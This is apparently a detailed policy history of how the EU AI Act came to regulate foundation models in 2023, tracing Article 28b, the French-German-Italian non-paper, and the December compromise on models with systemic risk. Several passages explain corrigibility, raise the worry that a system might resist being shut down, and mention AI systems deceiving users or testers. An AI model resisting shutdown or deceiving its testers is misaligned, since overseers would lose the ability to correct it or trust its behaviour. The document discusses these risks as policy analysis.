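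Someone who feared a catastrophe would have had the opposite complaint, that Parliament's text was too weak. The pause letter had asked for confidence that the risks were manageable, but Article 28b did not require it. Companies had to document the risks they could not mitigate, but no level of remaining risk would have barred a release. Parliament also exempted research, testing and development before release from the Act, except for tests in real-world conditions. A company that trained a dangerous model and kept it in its laboratory would therefore have owed none of these duties, although the pause letter had called for a pause in training.

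The words "reasonably foreseeable" also limit the article. A provider could plausibly argue that it had no duty to look for dangers nobody could foresee, which were the letter's main concern. The requirement of "predictability" partly addresses this, because it pushes the provider to build a model whose behaviour it can anticipate.

### Why the members wrote these rules

The members' reasons, given in recitals 60e to 60h, concern the supply chain. A firm that builds on someone else's model has no control over how the maker developed it and bargains from a weaker position. Members therefore wanted "a fair sharing of responsibilities along the AI value chain", a phrase already in the April draft. The binding text fits these reasons. Article 28b required the model's maker to supply the documents its customers needed. In Article 28a, Parliament cancelled unfair contract terms that a company imposed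 on a small firm supplying a high-risk system, such as a term excluding liability for gross negligence. Neither rule would do much to prevent an extinction, but both help a small European company that depends on an American supplier.

This complaint was more than a year old by 2023, so it cannot explain why Parliament acted that spring. ChatGPT's spread explains the timing better. Coulter and Mukherjee call it the fastest-growing app in history and report that its popularity led Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, and others to call for regulation. Between February and mid-March, before the pause letter, Tudorache went from excluding detailed rules to proposing them. In February he already knew of the warnings about human-like machines and thought them less pressing than data security, so they are unlikely to have changed his mind a few weeks later. The Council's December 2022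 position also covered general-purpose AI, so Parliament's negotiators would have needed an answer to it in the trilogue in any case.

ChatGPT prompted calls for stricter rules than Parliament chose. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal member, told Reuters that people inside and outside Parliament had wanted to ban ChatGPT or class it as high-risk. She praised the compromise as "innovation-friendly" because it avoided the high-risk label and set "requirements for transparency and quality". Her account fits Axel Voss's March objection to the high-risk class. Members who wanted lighter rules for foundation models could therefore vote for Article 28b as the mildest option likely to pass.

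One of the duties arose almost entirely from concerns about copyright. Getty Images was suing over the use of its pictures to train an image generator, and OpenAI faced criticism for refusing to describe its training data. According to Coulter and Mukherjee's sources, on 17 April Tudorache and Benifei proposed requiring companies to disclose copyrighted training material. The leaked draft already contained such a duty three days earlier, so 17 April is more likely the day they put it to the other groups. Voss wanted to go further and make companies ask rights holders for permission, but the others rejected this as too restrictive.

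Another group of researchers had argued for duties on model developers without appealing to the risk of extinction. *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk* (Hendrix, 2023) reports on their policy brief of April 2023. The group included Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, Timnit Gebru and Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Maximilian Gahntz of the Mozilla Foundation. More than 50 people and organisations signed the brief.

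They argued that general-purpose models had already caused "demonstrated and wide-ranging harms", and that a firm adding such a model to a product could not effectively correct them, so the law had to cover development, including the developer's choice of data and design. They also wanted to stop developers from using a standard legal disclaimer to escape responsibility. Mehtab Khan of Yale Law School, a co-author, gave the example of a model that imitates the work of musicians who have not been paid. A regulator would examine how the company had collected its data and on what licence terms.

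Article 28b follows much of this reasoning in its rules on data and design, but the brief is unlikely to be its source. Hendrix's article appeared on 13 April, one day before the leaked draft, and the rapporteurs had proposed bias checks and outside audits in March. Parliament also did not follow some of the brief's advice. The brief recommended the Council's definition and a broad category that would cover, for instance, Amazon's facial recognition service. Members chose their own definition and excluded models built for a narrower set of uses. The argument may still have reached members earlier by other routes, since West told Hendrix that work on the brief had begun before ChatGPT's launch. SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023) notes that the twelve members' letter followed an appeal by prominent AI experts to widen the Act.

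The brief makes it harder to attribute the general duties to catastrophic-risk arguments. Gebru and her colleagues argued from present harms and the pause letter from loss of control, but both wanted the law to bind the companies that make the models, so the adoption of a rule that suits both does not show whose arguments persuaded the legislators. Open Future, which works on open access to knowledge, likewise found in *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023) that the committees' text contained safeguards a broad civil-society coalition had sought.

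The extinction statement of 30 May came too late to influence these rules. The committees had voted 19 days earlier, and the passages of their text that Pinsent Masons quoted in May reappear almost unchanged in the June version. The list of protected interests is not evidence of concern about extinction either, since it repeats the interests that Parliament put in Article 1 as the purpose of the whole Act: health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy, the rule of law and the environment. A provider who foresaw a risk of human extinction would have to address it as a threat to health and safety, but members gave such a risk no special treatment, and their duties applied equally to models of all sizes.

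### The April draft compared with the adopted text

If the pause letter influenced Parliament's text, the evidence should be in wording added after 14 March that concerns about present harms, copyright or fairness to small firms would not explain. The April draft contains two possible examples, "corrigibility" and "large training runs", and Parliament adopted both.

| Subject | Leaked draft, 14 April | Adopted text, 14 June |
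|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Training that needs computing resources "above a very high threshold" | Same definition |
| AI Office and large training runs | Sets the threshold, records and monitors known runs, reports every year | Same tasks, now only for foundation models |
| Corrigibility | One of six properties the provider must design for | Same list of six |
| Independent experts | Take part in risk management and model evaluation | One example of an "appropriate" method |
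| Checks on business customers | Provider verifies their identity and samples their actual uses | Not in Article 28b |
| Serious incidents | Provider notifies the national authority | Not in Article 28b |
| Energy and resources | No duty | Provider measures consumption and follows standards to reduce it |
| Illegal content | Provider adopts adequate safeguards | Same, with protection for freedom of expression |
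| Copyrighted training data | Provider documents and discloses its use | Provider publishes a "sufficiently detailed summary" |

The requirement for independent scrutiny became weaker with each version. In March the rapporteurs wanted external audits. By 14 April they required "the involvement of independent experts", and in June involving such experts was only one method a provider could choose. The pause letter had called for stronger independent scrutiny. Lobbying may explain the change, as Microsoft had asked legislators to remove references to independent experts. Members may also have doubted that enough qualified auditors existed, a concern they raised in recital 60h, or agreed with the researchers' brief that the law should not endorse narrow methods of evaluation.

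Parliament's members, or their advisers, had adapted the deleted customer checks from a consumer-protection rule, although someone who feared that terrorists would use AI to make weapons might well propose similar checks. Under the April draft, a provider could give a business access to its model only after collecting a copy of an identity document, a trade-register number where there was one, and a promise to obey EU law. This list follows, almost word for word, Article 30 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, which obliges marketplaces to identify their sellers.

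"Corrigibility" has no such ordinary source in EU law. In AI safety research, it means that a system lets its operators correct it, including by changing its goals or shutting it down. The concern is that a system might resist being switched off if that would keep it from reaching its goal. The term is rare outside that field, so its use is fairly strong evidence by the standard for shared wording. Someone who knew the literature probably had a hand in the draft.

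It is unclear whether a member, an assistant or a lobbyist introduced the term, and whether it was in the text before the pause letter. Meyer's summary of the March proposal does not mention it, but a short news summary could easily have left it out. In the April draft, the members noted the numbers of earlier amendments beside several clauses on the supply chain but gave none for Article 28b, which suggests that its wording came out of the compromise talks.

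The other members may have accepted the word "corrigibility" without sharing safety researchers' reason for using it. Neither the April draft nor the adopted Article 28b defines it, and a lawyer could take it to mean only that a provider must be able to fix errors. The Commission's 2021 proposal already required that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it, for example with a stop button. Since Article 28b required only an "appropriate level" of corrigibility, a provider could have complied without testing whether its model would resist a shutdown.

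The adopted text comes close to discussing loss of control in a few other places. In recital 6a, members wrote of "new potential risks that may arise by delegating control to AI systems", especially systems that change after release. However, the sentences that follow are about calculations that people cannot trace and the resulting problems of accountability. Members also told the AI Office to examine trends including "emerging systemic threats" from AI, European competitiveness and digital skills.

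The pause letter is more likely to have influenced the rules on large training runs. They resemble the Future of Life Institute's ideas about tracking and measuring computing power, published by 31 March, two weeks before the draft. None of the other pressures readily explains why Parliament would want a record of the biggest training runs. Copyright holders care which works a company used, and small firms need documentation for the model they buy, whatever its size. Concern about energy use might explain it, but members covered that in a separate duty. The simplest explanation is a general fear about what the most powerful models might do, although researchers and officials outside the institute were also using computing power as a measure.

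Parliament gave this provision little force. The definition contained no number, leaving the AI Office to set the threshold later through guidelines. Parliament imagined the Office as an independent EU agency, unlike the Commission body that later took the name. Developers that crossed the threshold would have had no additional duties. The Office would have recorded only "known instances", and Article 28b did not oblige a company to report a training run unless it was releasing the model. The Office would also have published an annual report on the development, "proliferation" and use of foundation models, with policy options, so members may have intended the record as preparation for later rules.

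Those rules came sooner than the June text implied. In December 2023 a compromise proposal from the Council of the EU (2023) used two quantitative thresholds to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk. Before that, Parliament's negotiators had to defend binding duties for foundation models against opposition from the governments of France, Germany and Italy.

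## The French, German and Italian opposition of November 2023

The Parliament, Council and Commission began their trilogue on the AI Act in June 2023. Governments in the Council worried that Parliament's rules were too broad, since Article 28b covered every foundation model regardless of size. The Commission proposed a compromise with light duties for most models and stricter ones for the most capable. The negotiators seemed close to accepting this "two-tier" approach at their meeting on 24 October, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update* (2023). Within three weeks, the French, German and Italian governments had turned against it.

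### The breakdown of 10 November

On Friday 10 November the negotiators' staff held a technical trilogue on foundation models and general-purpose AI. Spanish officials held the Council presidency and spoke for all the governments. They had no clear mandate because France and Germany, with Italian support, had led a push to withdraw the tiered approach. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that Parliament's representatives left the room together. One of them, Axel Voss's adviser Kai Zenner, recalled in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* that on the day he would have put the law's chances at "maybe 0% or 10%".

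Three of the 27 governments could obstruct statutory rules on foundation models because of how the Council votes. A qualified majority requires 55% of member states representing 65% of the EU's population, and France, Germany and Italy together have about 47% of that population. They formally needed a fourth government to block a text, but a presidency was unlikely to try to outvote the three largest states on a law about their own industries. Table.Media judged on 21 November that a majority for such rules was now out of reach.

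The negotiators also had little time. The next political trilogue was due on 6 December, Spain's presidency ended with the year, and the European elections could delay the law until early 2025 if there was no deal by about February, according to TIME's *E.U.'s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*. On 15 November the co-rapporteur Brando Benifei described a way to reach a deal that he did not want, which was to omit foundation models from the text and leave them to a future AI body and to implementing acts, much as the Council had done with general-purpose AI in 2022.

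The three governments circulated their joint non-paper, an informal position document, on Saturday 18 November. A parliamentary official told Euractiv, "This is a declaration of war" (*France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models*, 2023). Axel Voss, who in March had resisted classing ChatGPT as high-risk, wrote that Parliament could not accept the proposal. His objection matters more than the Greens' because he belonged to the centre-right and had been among the members most worried about burdens on business. The Commission offered a softer version of its two tiers on 19 November, but Parliament and the Council made no progress on the subject when they met again on 27 November, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

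### Mandatory self-regulation

In *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), France, Germany and Italy supported a comprehensive AI law that would cover general-purpose AI *systems*, such as chatbots. They opposed binding rules for the underlying *models*, calling such rules "un-tested norms", and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in the meantime. The codes could draw their principles from the G7's Hiroshima process, in which seven large democracies had agreed on voluntary guidance for AI developers.

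The mandatory part was the model card, a short document that describes a model. The governments wanted one for every foundation model, based on what developers already published. A card could cover, for example, the number of parameters, the intended use, the known limits, the results of bias studies, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. A public body could help write guidelines and check the cards. Companies could report a developer that broke its code of conduct, and the public body would publish suspected violations.

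Article 28b would have placed seven duties on the Lyon company, and three more because its model writes text. The non-paper would instead have required it to publish a description of the model. If a study had found that the model ranked job applicants by ethnic origin, the company would have had to disclose this, but the non-paper did not require it to correct the problem.

The governments proposed no sanctions at first. Sanctions could follow after an observation period of unspecified length, but only if developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements and failed to correct reported breaches, and only after an impact assessment. Because only transparency breaches could trigger this process, a company could release a model that helps people make weapons, disclose this accurately on its model card, and avoid sanctions.

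It is unclear what "mandatory" meant in this scheme. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, which relies on Reuters, describes voluntary rules that would bind the companies that sign up to them. In the non-paper itself, the governments require a card for every model, whether or not its developer has signed up, but they do not say what would happen to a developer that published nothing. In *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Bareis, 2023), Jascha Bareis, a researcher in Karlsruhe, asked how a rule can be mandatory without enforcement or sanctions. Critics could also point to X, formerly Twitter, which had recently left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation, a move the Commission could not prevent.

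### Does the risk lie in the model or in its use?

The whole proposal depends on the claim that the "inherent risks" of AI come from how people apply it, not from the technology. The governments did not argue for this claim at length, but other opponents of the rules did.

The same model can suggest synonyms to a novelist or reject loan applicants for a bank, and only the second use can deprive someone of a mortgage. The model's maker seldom knows how each customer uses it. Germany's digital industry association, Bitkom, argued on these grounds that a provider can neither foresee nor fully prevent the effects of what others build on its model, and that a model's size does not measure its risk. If so, any duty on the maker will either be vague or depend on some proxy for danger. DIGITALEUROPE (2023) and other industry associations objected in a joint letter of 23 November that nobody could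 measure whether a model was "very capable" or "high-impact". Rules on use avoid this difficulty, because a regulator can examine how the loan software treats real applicants and fine the bank.

Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French start-up Mistral AI, gave the best-known version of this argument, recorded in Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023) and Willison (2023). He called models a tool, "almost as a programming language". Although people can write malware in C, he argued, governments ban the malware and strengthen networks rather than regulate the language. He said language models only offer "a higher level of abstraction", and "nothing in their behaviour justifies a change in the regulatory framework".

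On the other side, the upstream argument holds that some dangers are present in a model before anyone has chosen a use for it. Its weaker form concerns ordinary defects. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023) argues that if the training data are biased, the products built on the model will discriminate more, whatever the product developers do. A model card would not answer this familiar complaint about fairness along the supply chain. The card would disclose the fault to a small firm, but only the supplier could repair it.

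The argument is stronger when applied to people who want to do harm. The institute observed that few other products can give people instructions for writing malware, building weapons or spreading pathogens. Verfassungsblog's *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* cites a similar concern from the Dutch cyber security centre about help with biological and chemical terrorism. A terrorist will not check whether he is complying with the law, so if he gets what he needs directly from a model, the law can reach only him and the company that made it. Of the two, only the company can act in advance, by removing dangerous material from the training data or teaching the model to refuse.

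Mensch's analogy is weak here because a person who writes malware in C must already know how, whereas a model that writes it on request supplies the skill. His "higher level of abstraction" means that the user needs to know less. His remedy of banning the misuse and strengthening the defences also suits cyberattacks, after which a hospital can restore its computers, much better than epidemics, whose victims cannot be brought back. But how much the models of 2023 added to what a determined person could find in a library was an open question, and neither Mensch nor the institute backed their claims with a measurement.

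The three governments had a good reply to the terrorist example. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe is using a general-purpose AI *system*, and they were willing to regulate those. OpenAI would then have had to make ChatGPT refuse, even if GPT-4 itself remained outside the law. The distinction between system and model hardly matters for a company that sells its model only through its own product, but it matters a great deal when a developer publishes the model for anyone to download, because the user then needs no system provider and the developer cannot take the model back. Mistral did this with Mixtral 8x7B, a strong new model it released two days after the negotiators reached their deal in December, as Verfassungsblog noted.

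Loss of control poses a different problem for the application argument, because a system that deceived its testers would be dangerous in the laboratory, before it had any application. The Future of Life Institute touched on this when it wrote, "No other product can autonomously deceive users." But it gave no example, and in November 2023 this claim was much more speculative than the one about malware.

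To exclude binding rules for models, the governments had to show that no serious risk arises before a model is put to use. The weaker claim that most risk depends on use is plausible, but it only justifies strict rules for uses. Their own proposal suggests they doubted the stronger claim. They wanted the codes to ensure "the security of the foundation models against abuse" and expected developers to report on red-teaming. Both measures make sense only if a model can be more or less dangerous before anyone builds a product on it.

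### Uncertainty as a reason to wait

The three governments did not mention extinction or loss of control in their non-paper. Other opponents of the rules responded to the fears about AI voiced in 2023, usually in a sentence or two. The German AI Association said that Parliament's course reflected "an unfounded and disproportionate fear of a new technology", according to heise online's *Business Leaders Sound the Alarm*. Bruno Le Maire, the French finance minister, said "Before regulating, we must innovate" at the British government's AI Safety Summit in early November, where much of the discussion was about the most advanced models.

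Executives of European companies had given the fullest answer in June 2023, in the open letter *Artificial Intelligence* to the EU institutions. They wrote that "we know very little about the real risks", and concluded that the law should state broad principles and leave a body of experts to adapt them as concrete risks emerged. The supporters of the pause letter had also started from how little was known, but they saw not knowing what a model might do as a reason to hold it back.

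Which conclusion is better depends on the harm. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice, a regulator can wait for complaints and use them to write a better rule than it could have written in advance. That makes no sense if the first bad case kills a great many people. The executives' approach was therefore reasonable for most of the harms the Act was about, but it did not address the catastrophic ones. To address those, the executives or the governments would have had to argue that such harms were too improbable to justify the cost of the rules, and neither gave an estimate to support that argument.

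The three governments had material for an argument against precaution. *A law for foundation models*, which favoured rules for the sake of fair competition, cited studies suggesting that some "emergent abilities", skills that seem to appear suddenly as models grow, might vanish when researchers measured them differently. If developers can predict a model's abilities, the case for precaution is weaker.

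Mensch and Mistral's two other founders were among those who signed the June letter, which also listed "duty of care in model development" and safety testing before the release of new models among the "requirements that must be enforced". By November Mensch was saying that nothing about the models justified new rules, and the governments ignored the letter's concession and proposed no sanctions.

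### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and their governments

Mistral launched in May 2023 and raised €105 million four weeks later. In November it had about eighteen employees, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Cédric O, President Emmanuel Macron's former secretary of state for digital affairs, was a part-owner and adviser. He ran the company's relations with the EU from a Brussels office it had opened over the summer. He and Mensch both sat on the committee the French government had set up in September to advise it on generative AI. In October O warned that the AI Act could "kill" Mistral.

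O had organised the June letter with René Obermann, the chairman of Airbus, and Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, whose venture fund La Famiglia had invested in Mistral. Accounts vary from 150 signatories to more than 160, including the heads of Siemens, Renault, Carrefour and Danone, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. They complained of "disproportionate compliance costs" for foundation models and predicted that innovative companies would leave Europe. Most of them ran firms that would buy such models, and rules on the makers might have protected those firms. Dragos Tudorache, Parliament's other co-rapporteur, replied that "the aggressive lobby of a few" had hijacked serious companies, and that the draft required transparency and "nothing else". But Article 28b of the draft also required providers to reduce risks and check their data.

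Nobody from Aleph Alpha, the leading German developer, signed the letter, but its chief executive, Jonas Andrulis, publicly took the same position. "Use cases yes, but foundational technology not at all," he said of regulation at an event in October. Robert Habeck, the German economy minister, was on the panel with him and named Aleph Alpha as the kind of company that might struggle with rules that very large firms could manage. Habeck later joined the press conference where the company announced $500 million in new funding, and said, "If Europe has the best regulation but no European companies, we haven't won much." The state of Baden-Württemberg already used Aleph Alpha's technology in its administration, and the federal digital minister, Volker Wissing, hoped to do the same.

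All of this is documented in the companies' own statements, the letter's list of names or press reports of public events. The claim that the companies caused their governments' position is an inference, though several writers present it as fact. Bareis wrote that the three countries acted "under pressure from" Aleph Alpha and Mistral. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that O "played a key role in pushing the French government" but cited no document or witness for this, although it has published minutes and position papers from other companies. The Future of Life Institute was more careful and wrote that the governments were "presumably" protecting the two firms.

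It is plausible that a start-up influenced the French government, since one of its part-owners had recently been the minister responsible for its field. But the French and German governments may already have seen regulation as an obstacle to the national AI industries they wanted to build. Macron had announced €500 million for AI "champions" in June, and the German government planned to nearly double its funding for AI research.

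The non-paper's wording gives some evidence of its origins. After the French, German and Italian economy ministers met in Rome in late October, they announced their commitment to "reducing unnecessary administrative burdens on Companies that would hinder Europe's ability to innovate". The non-paper repeats this phrase word for word, including the capital C. This links it to ministers who were responsible for industrial growth and had met technology companies around the same time to discuss industrial cooperation. The distinction between regulating applications and regulating the technology is weaker evidence. Wissing, Mensch and the non-paper all used it, but Microsoft had made the same argument to the Commission in March 2023, before Mistral existed, and the Commission had already built its 2021 proposal around uses of AI.

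How far France's position had changed depends on how one reads the text its presidency proposed in May 2022. TIME says the text regulated foundation models regardless of how people used them and set requirements for their training data, which would make the non-paper a reversal. Kutterer says the duties applied only to systems that might be used for high-risk purposes. In that case France had moved less, since in the non-paper it still accepted rules for general-purpose systems.

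A wish to protect small companies also doesn't explain why the governments rejected two tiers. The Future Society, a think tank, estimated that about ten providers would fall into the strictest category under discussion in October, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. A company of eighteen people would probably have been in the lighter tier, with an advantage over its American rivals. According to The Decoder, the governments feared that customers would trust smaller European providers less if only the large ones had to follow a code. Mistral may also have hoped to build upper-tier models soon. In either case, large American companies gained from the governments' stance, and Google had asked the negotiators in October to reject the upper tier.

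The national-champion explanation fits Italy least well. None of these accounts names an Italian developer with a comparable stake, and the Italian representation in Brussels did not answer TIME's questions.

European businesses were divided over the three governments' position. The main French and German employers' federations, MEDEF and BDI, wrote to the negotiators to oppose the two tiers, Table.Media reported shortly before the non-paper. Germany's chambers of commerce, the DIHK, wanted a moderate approach that left model makers with some responsibility, and said that a G7 code should not replace transparency requirements. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents 45,000 firms, wanted foundation models regulated, arguing that its members would otherwise carry the burden.

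O's warning did not come true, at least in the first years. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for MLex that in March 2025 Mensch still thought the Act premature and too focused on technology, but called it "in a workable state" and not Europe's biggest problem. The duties for general-purpose models had not yet started to apply, so his remark shows only that the coming duties had not scared off Mistral's investors or founders.

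### The campaign against the non-paper

The critics of the non-paper included scientists, authors, regulators and lobby groups, and most of them focused on who would bear the consequences of a model's faults. In an open letter to Macron, Giorgia Meloni and Olaf Scholz on 26 November, *Urging the Approval of the EU AI Act* (AI4People, 2023), the European institute Atomium and its AI4People forum warned that self-regulating companies might put profit before public safety and endanger human rights. In a statement the same day, *The AI Act and the defense of the public good* (AI4People, 2023), the forum turned the politicians' own competition argument against them by accusing the three governments of representing "non-European interests". Netzwerk Autorenrechte, an association of authors and translators, complained about the loss of transparency and liability. In a press release, the Datenschutzkonferenz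 (2023), the joint body of Germany's data protection authorities, contrasted self-regulation without sanctions with Parliament's minimum standards for data quality, explainability and cybersecurity.

On 28 November a group of AI experts wrote to the German government. In the sentence Bareis quotes, they warned that if the negotiators dropped foundation models, "a weakened or failed AI Act would be regarded as a historic failure". In that sentence they appealed to the reputation of the law and of the politicians responsible for it, and named no particular danger.

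Of the organisations that worried about human extinction, the Future of Life Institute came closest to making a catastrophic-risk argument, with its lines on weapons, pathogens and deception. But it used neither "extinction" nor "loss of control" in its case against the non-paper, and it spent far more words on small firms, the weakness of voluntary codes, and model cards. Model cards, which Google researchers introduced in 2019, rely on developers' assessments of themselves. The institute recommended mandatory testing of models by both the developer and outsiders, and the detailed technical documentation in Parliament's text instead of model cards. It had taken largely the same approach in Brussels in 2022.

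The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, was more explicit in *Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future*, which criticised the three governments' proposal and called on political leaders to prepare for the moment when AI systems "start to outsmart humans". It also made the usual fairness argument that the rules would fall on smaller businesses while a handful of large companies regulated themselves.

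ControlAI, a British campaign group, makes the boldest claim of success, saying in *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* that it "defeated" the exemption. It then campaigned against deepfakes, and since March 2025 it has campaigned against superintelligence, citing warnings that it could lead to human extinction. In its 2023 campaign it argued that developers could not predict the abilities of their models, which is a step towards a catastrophic-risk argument. Its other argument was that small businesses would be "entirely liable" for harm the models caused, and it commissioned a YouGov poll on liability. Davies reports in *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists* that more than 80% of the 1,000 respondents in France, Germany, Italy and Spain wanted the companies that make AI models to be legally liable for damage. Liability is easy to support in a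 poll, and respondents did not have to weigh it against jobs or investment.

ControlAI attracted press coverage, and the exemption failed. But Parliament's negotiators had walked out on 10 November, eight days before the non-paper circulated, and members from the Greens to Voss had rejected the governments' approach before the month's open letters appeared. Commissioner Thierry Breton had also publicly criticised the three governments. ControlAI cites no French, German or Italian official saying that its campaign changed anyone's mind. At most, the campaign may have made it more awkward for the three governments to hold out.

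By the end of the month there were signs of compromise. On 30 November the German AI Association (2023), whose chairman had signed the June letter, welcomed the efforts to reconcile Parliament with the three governments. On 7 December, while negotiations continued, an expert at a Science Media Center (2023) briefing for German journalists said that the "fundamental opposition" of Germany, France and Italy had apparently not prevailed. He presumed that the emerging deal followed the Spanish presidency's compromise proposal of 28 November.

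## The December 2023 agreement on models with systemic risk

The Spanish presidency's compromise of 28 November grew out of a scheme negotiators had discussed since early October. At the trilogue of 2 and 3 October, the Commission orally suggested "a two-tier compromise solution", according to Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023), which relays reporting by the French news site Contexte. Every developer of a foundation model would follow good practices such as documentation and testing. Developers of models with "significant impact" would also face evaluation or outside audits. Nobody had decided how to tell the two groups apart, though one source thought "size could be a criterion".

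### The drafts of October and November

By the trilogue of 24 October, Spanish officials had turned two tiers into three. European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a joint statement with Aleph Alpha and two other companies, describes transparency rules for all foundation models and additional requirements for "very capable" ones. The third tier covered general-purpose systems "at scale", apparently those with very many users. Google objected in its *non paper AIA tiered approach* (2023) that this tier overlapped with the rules for very capable models. It also called computing power, training data and user numbers unsuitable as thresholds. Google again asked for the rules to be limited to high-risk applications, and wanted the Commission to write a code of practice with industry and AI experts for developers of the most advanced models.

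According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the legal text that the presidency presented on 5 November would have required all providers to document what their models could and could not do and to prove that they complied with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful, "high-impact" models would also have had to register them in an EU database, assess their systemic risks and undergo audits. Under a second Spanish proposal, on supervision, the Commission alone would have enforced certain duties and could have demanded access to a model, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023).

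Parliament and the Council disagreed about who should define "high-impact". The Council wanted the Commission to do so within 18 months of the law's entry into force, while Parliament considered the decision too important to leave out of the Act. According to IAPP's *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria*, Dragos Tudorache and Brando Benifei drafted four criteria with firm thresholds for a meeting on 9 November. The talks broke down the next day.

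On 19 November, the Commission proposed a text to rescue the negotiations. It replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", the term used in the final Act. The text asked ordinary providers for model cards, as the three governments had wanted, and introduced codes of practice. It kept additional duties for models with systemic risk and proposed to identify these models, at first, by computing power. The law firm Taylor Wessing found no mention of sanctions in the text. Agence Europe reported that Parliament's negotiators could accept a code if the law also contained basic obligations.

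The Spanish officials' compromise of 28 November built on the Commission's text. In a note to the governments' ambassadors, the Council of the European Union described it as combining "only very limited obligations" with codes of practice. The officials asked the governments whether they could also accept energy reporting and an exemption for open-source models.

When the negotiators met eight days later, they had a new draft. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, dated 6 December, is stricter than the earlier draft towards the most capable models and lighter on the rest. In both drafts, officials measured computing power in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one basic calculation. The total number of FLOP used to train a model is a measure of its scale.

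| Subject | Presidency's compromise, 28 November | Draft of 6 December |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute that creates a presumption of high-impact capabilities | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^25 FLOP |
| 10,000 business users in the EU | Creates a presumption of significant market impact | One factor the Commission considers when it designates a model |
| Changing the threshold | Commission, by implementing act | Commission, by delegated act |
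| Model evaluation | Duty of all providers | Duty for models with systemic risk |
| Adversarial testing | Provider describes any tests it has done | Duty for models with systemic risk |
| Systemic risks to assess | Those from release and use | Those from development too |
| Energy use | Question to the governments | Duty to report for models with systemic risk |
| Open-source models | Question to the governments | Exempt from most duties, unless they pose systemic risk |

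It is unclear who obtained each change. According to a note at the top, the later draft marks changes from a second version of the Commission's compromise, so Commission officials probably wrote much of it. The switch to delegated acts was a concession to Parliament, because governments have more say over implementing acts. The presidency had warned the governments on 28 November that it might have to concede this.

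The trilogue began at 3 pm on Wednesday 6 December. Agence Europe reported that the negotiators settled the rules on models in the first 22 hours, before suspending the session. On 7 December the presidency circulated the draft on which Kutterer based her analysis, which kept the two tiers and the threshold of 10^25. Accounts of the deal differ slightly. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) lists energy reporting among the duties for all models, while Deutsch's *Here’s how the EU will regulate AI tools like OpenAI’s ChatGPT* (2023) lists it only for models with systemic risk. The negotiators spent Friday 8 December on banned practices and policing, and announced a political agreement on the whole Act shortly before midnight.

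### What each tier had to do

Under the draft of 6 December, the Lyon company would have four main duties instead of the ten in Parliament's June text if its model stayed below the threshold. It would write technical documentation covering, for example, the model's size, the origin of its training data and the computing power used, and give it to the authorities on request. It would tell firms that build on its model enough to understand the model's capabilities and limits. It would adopt a policy to respect EU copyright law, which lets rights holders opt their works out of automated data mining. It would also publish a summary of the content used for training.

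The company would no longer have to reduce foreseeable risks or check its data for bias. If its model ranked job applicants by ethnic origin, it would have to tell its customers about the limitation, much as the three governments' non-paper had proposed. For ordinary models, the negotiators therefore came closer to the non-paper than to Article 28b. However, they added the copyright rules and backed the duties with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, which the three governments had at first wanted to avoid.

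Those copyright rules reach further than anything else in the package. The drafters wrote in a recital that a provider should comply wherever it trained its model, so a Californian company could not use more permissive American law as a reason to ignore a European publisher's reservation of rights. Parliament proposed another recital, under which the training summary should be "comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", for instance by listing the main data collections.

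A provider whose model counted as posing systemic risk would have six more duties:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- record serious incidents and report them to the Commission without undue delay;
- conduct adversarial testing, also called red-teaming;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack;
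- document and report its energy consumption.

Under the duty to mitigate, developers of models that help people make weapons could no longer just describe the danger on a model card, as the non-paper would have allowed. The cybersecurity duty is relevant to the same danger, because a thief who copies a model can run it without the developer's safeguards. The agreement also restored the incident reporting that Parliament had dropped in the spring.

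But the drafters did not say how much risk could remain after mitigation, and these articles did not require providers to obtain approval before training or releasing a model. The agreement also weakened outside scrutiny again. The Spanish presidency's early November text had included audits, but Deutsch, who saw the final compromise, reports that companies could test their models "either internally or externally".

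The agreement kept codes of practice but changed their function. Providers could use a code to show that they met their legal duties until European standards existed. If a provider of a systemic-risk model rejected the code, it would have to satisfy the Commission that its own methods were adequate. If nobody finished a code in time, or if the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could set the rules itself in implementing acts. A company could therefore leave a code, as X had left the one on disinformation, but it would still be bound by the law. The drafters also wrote that risk management under the codes should be proportionate and should consider the "severity and probability" of systemic risks, the two quantities used in expected-value reasoning.

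### The threshold of 10^25 FLOP

A company that trains a model on 10,000 chips, each sustaining 4×10^14 FLOP per second, performs 4×10^18 FLOP per second in total. It reaches 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days and would need about nine and a half months to reach 10^26. The assumed chip speed is roughly 40% of the theoretical peak of an Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023.

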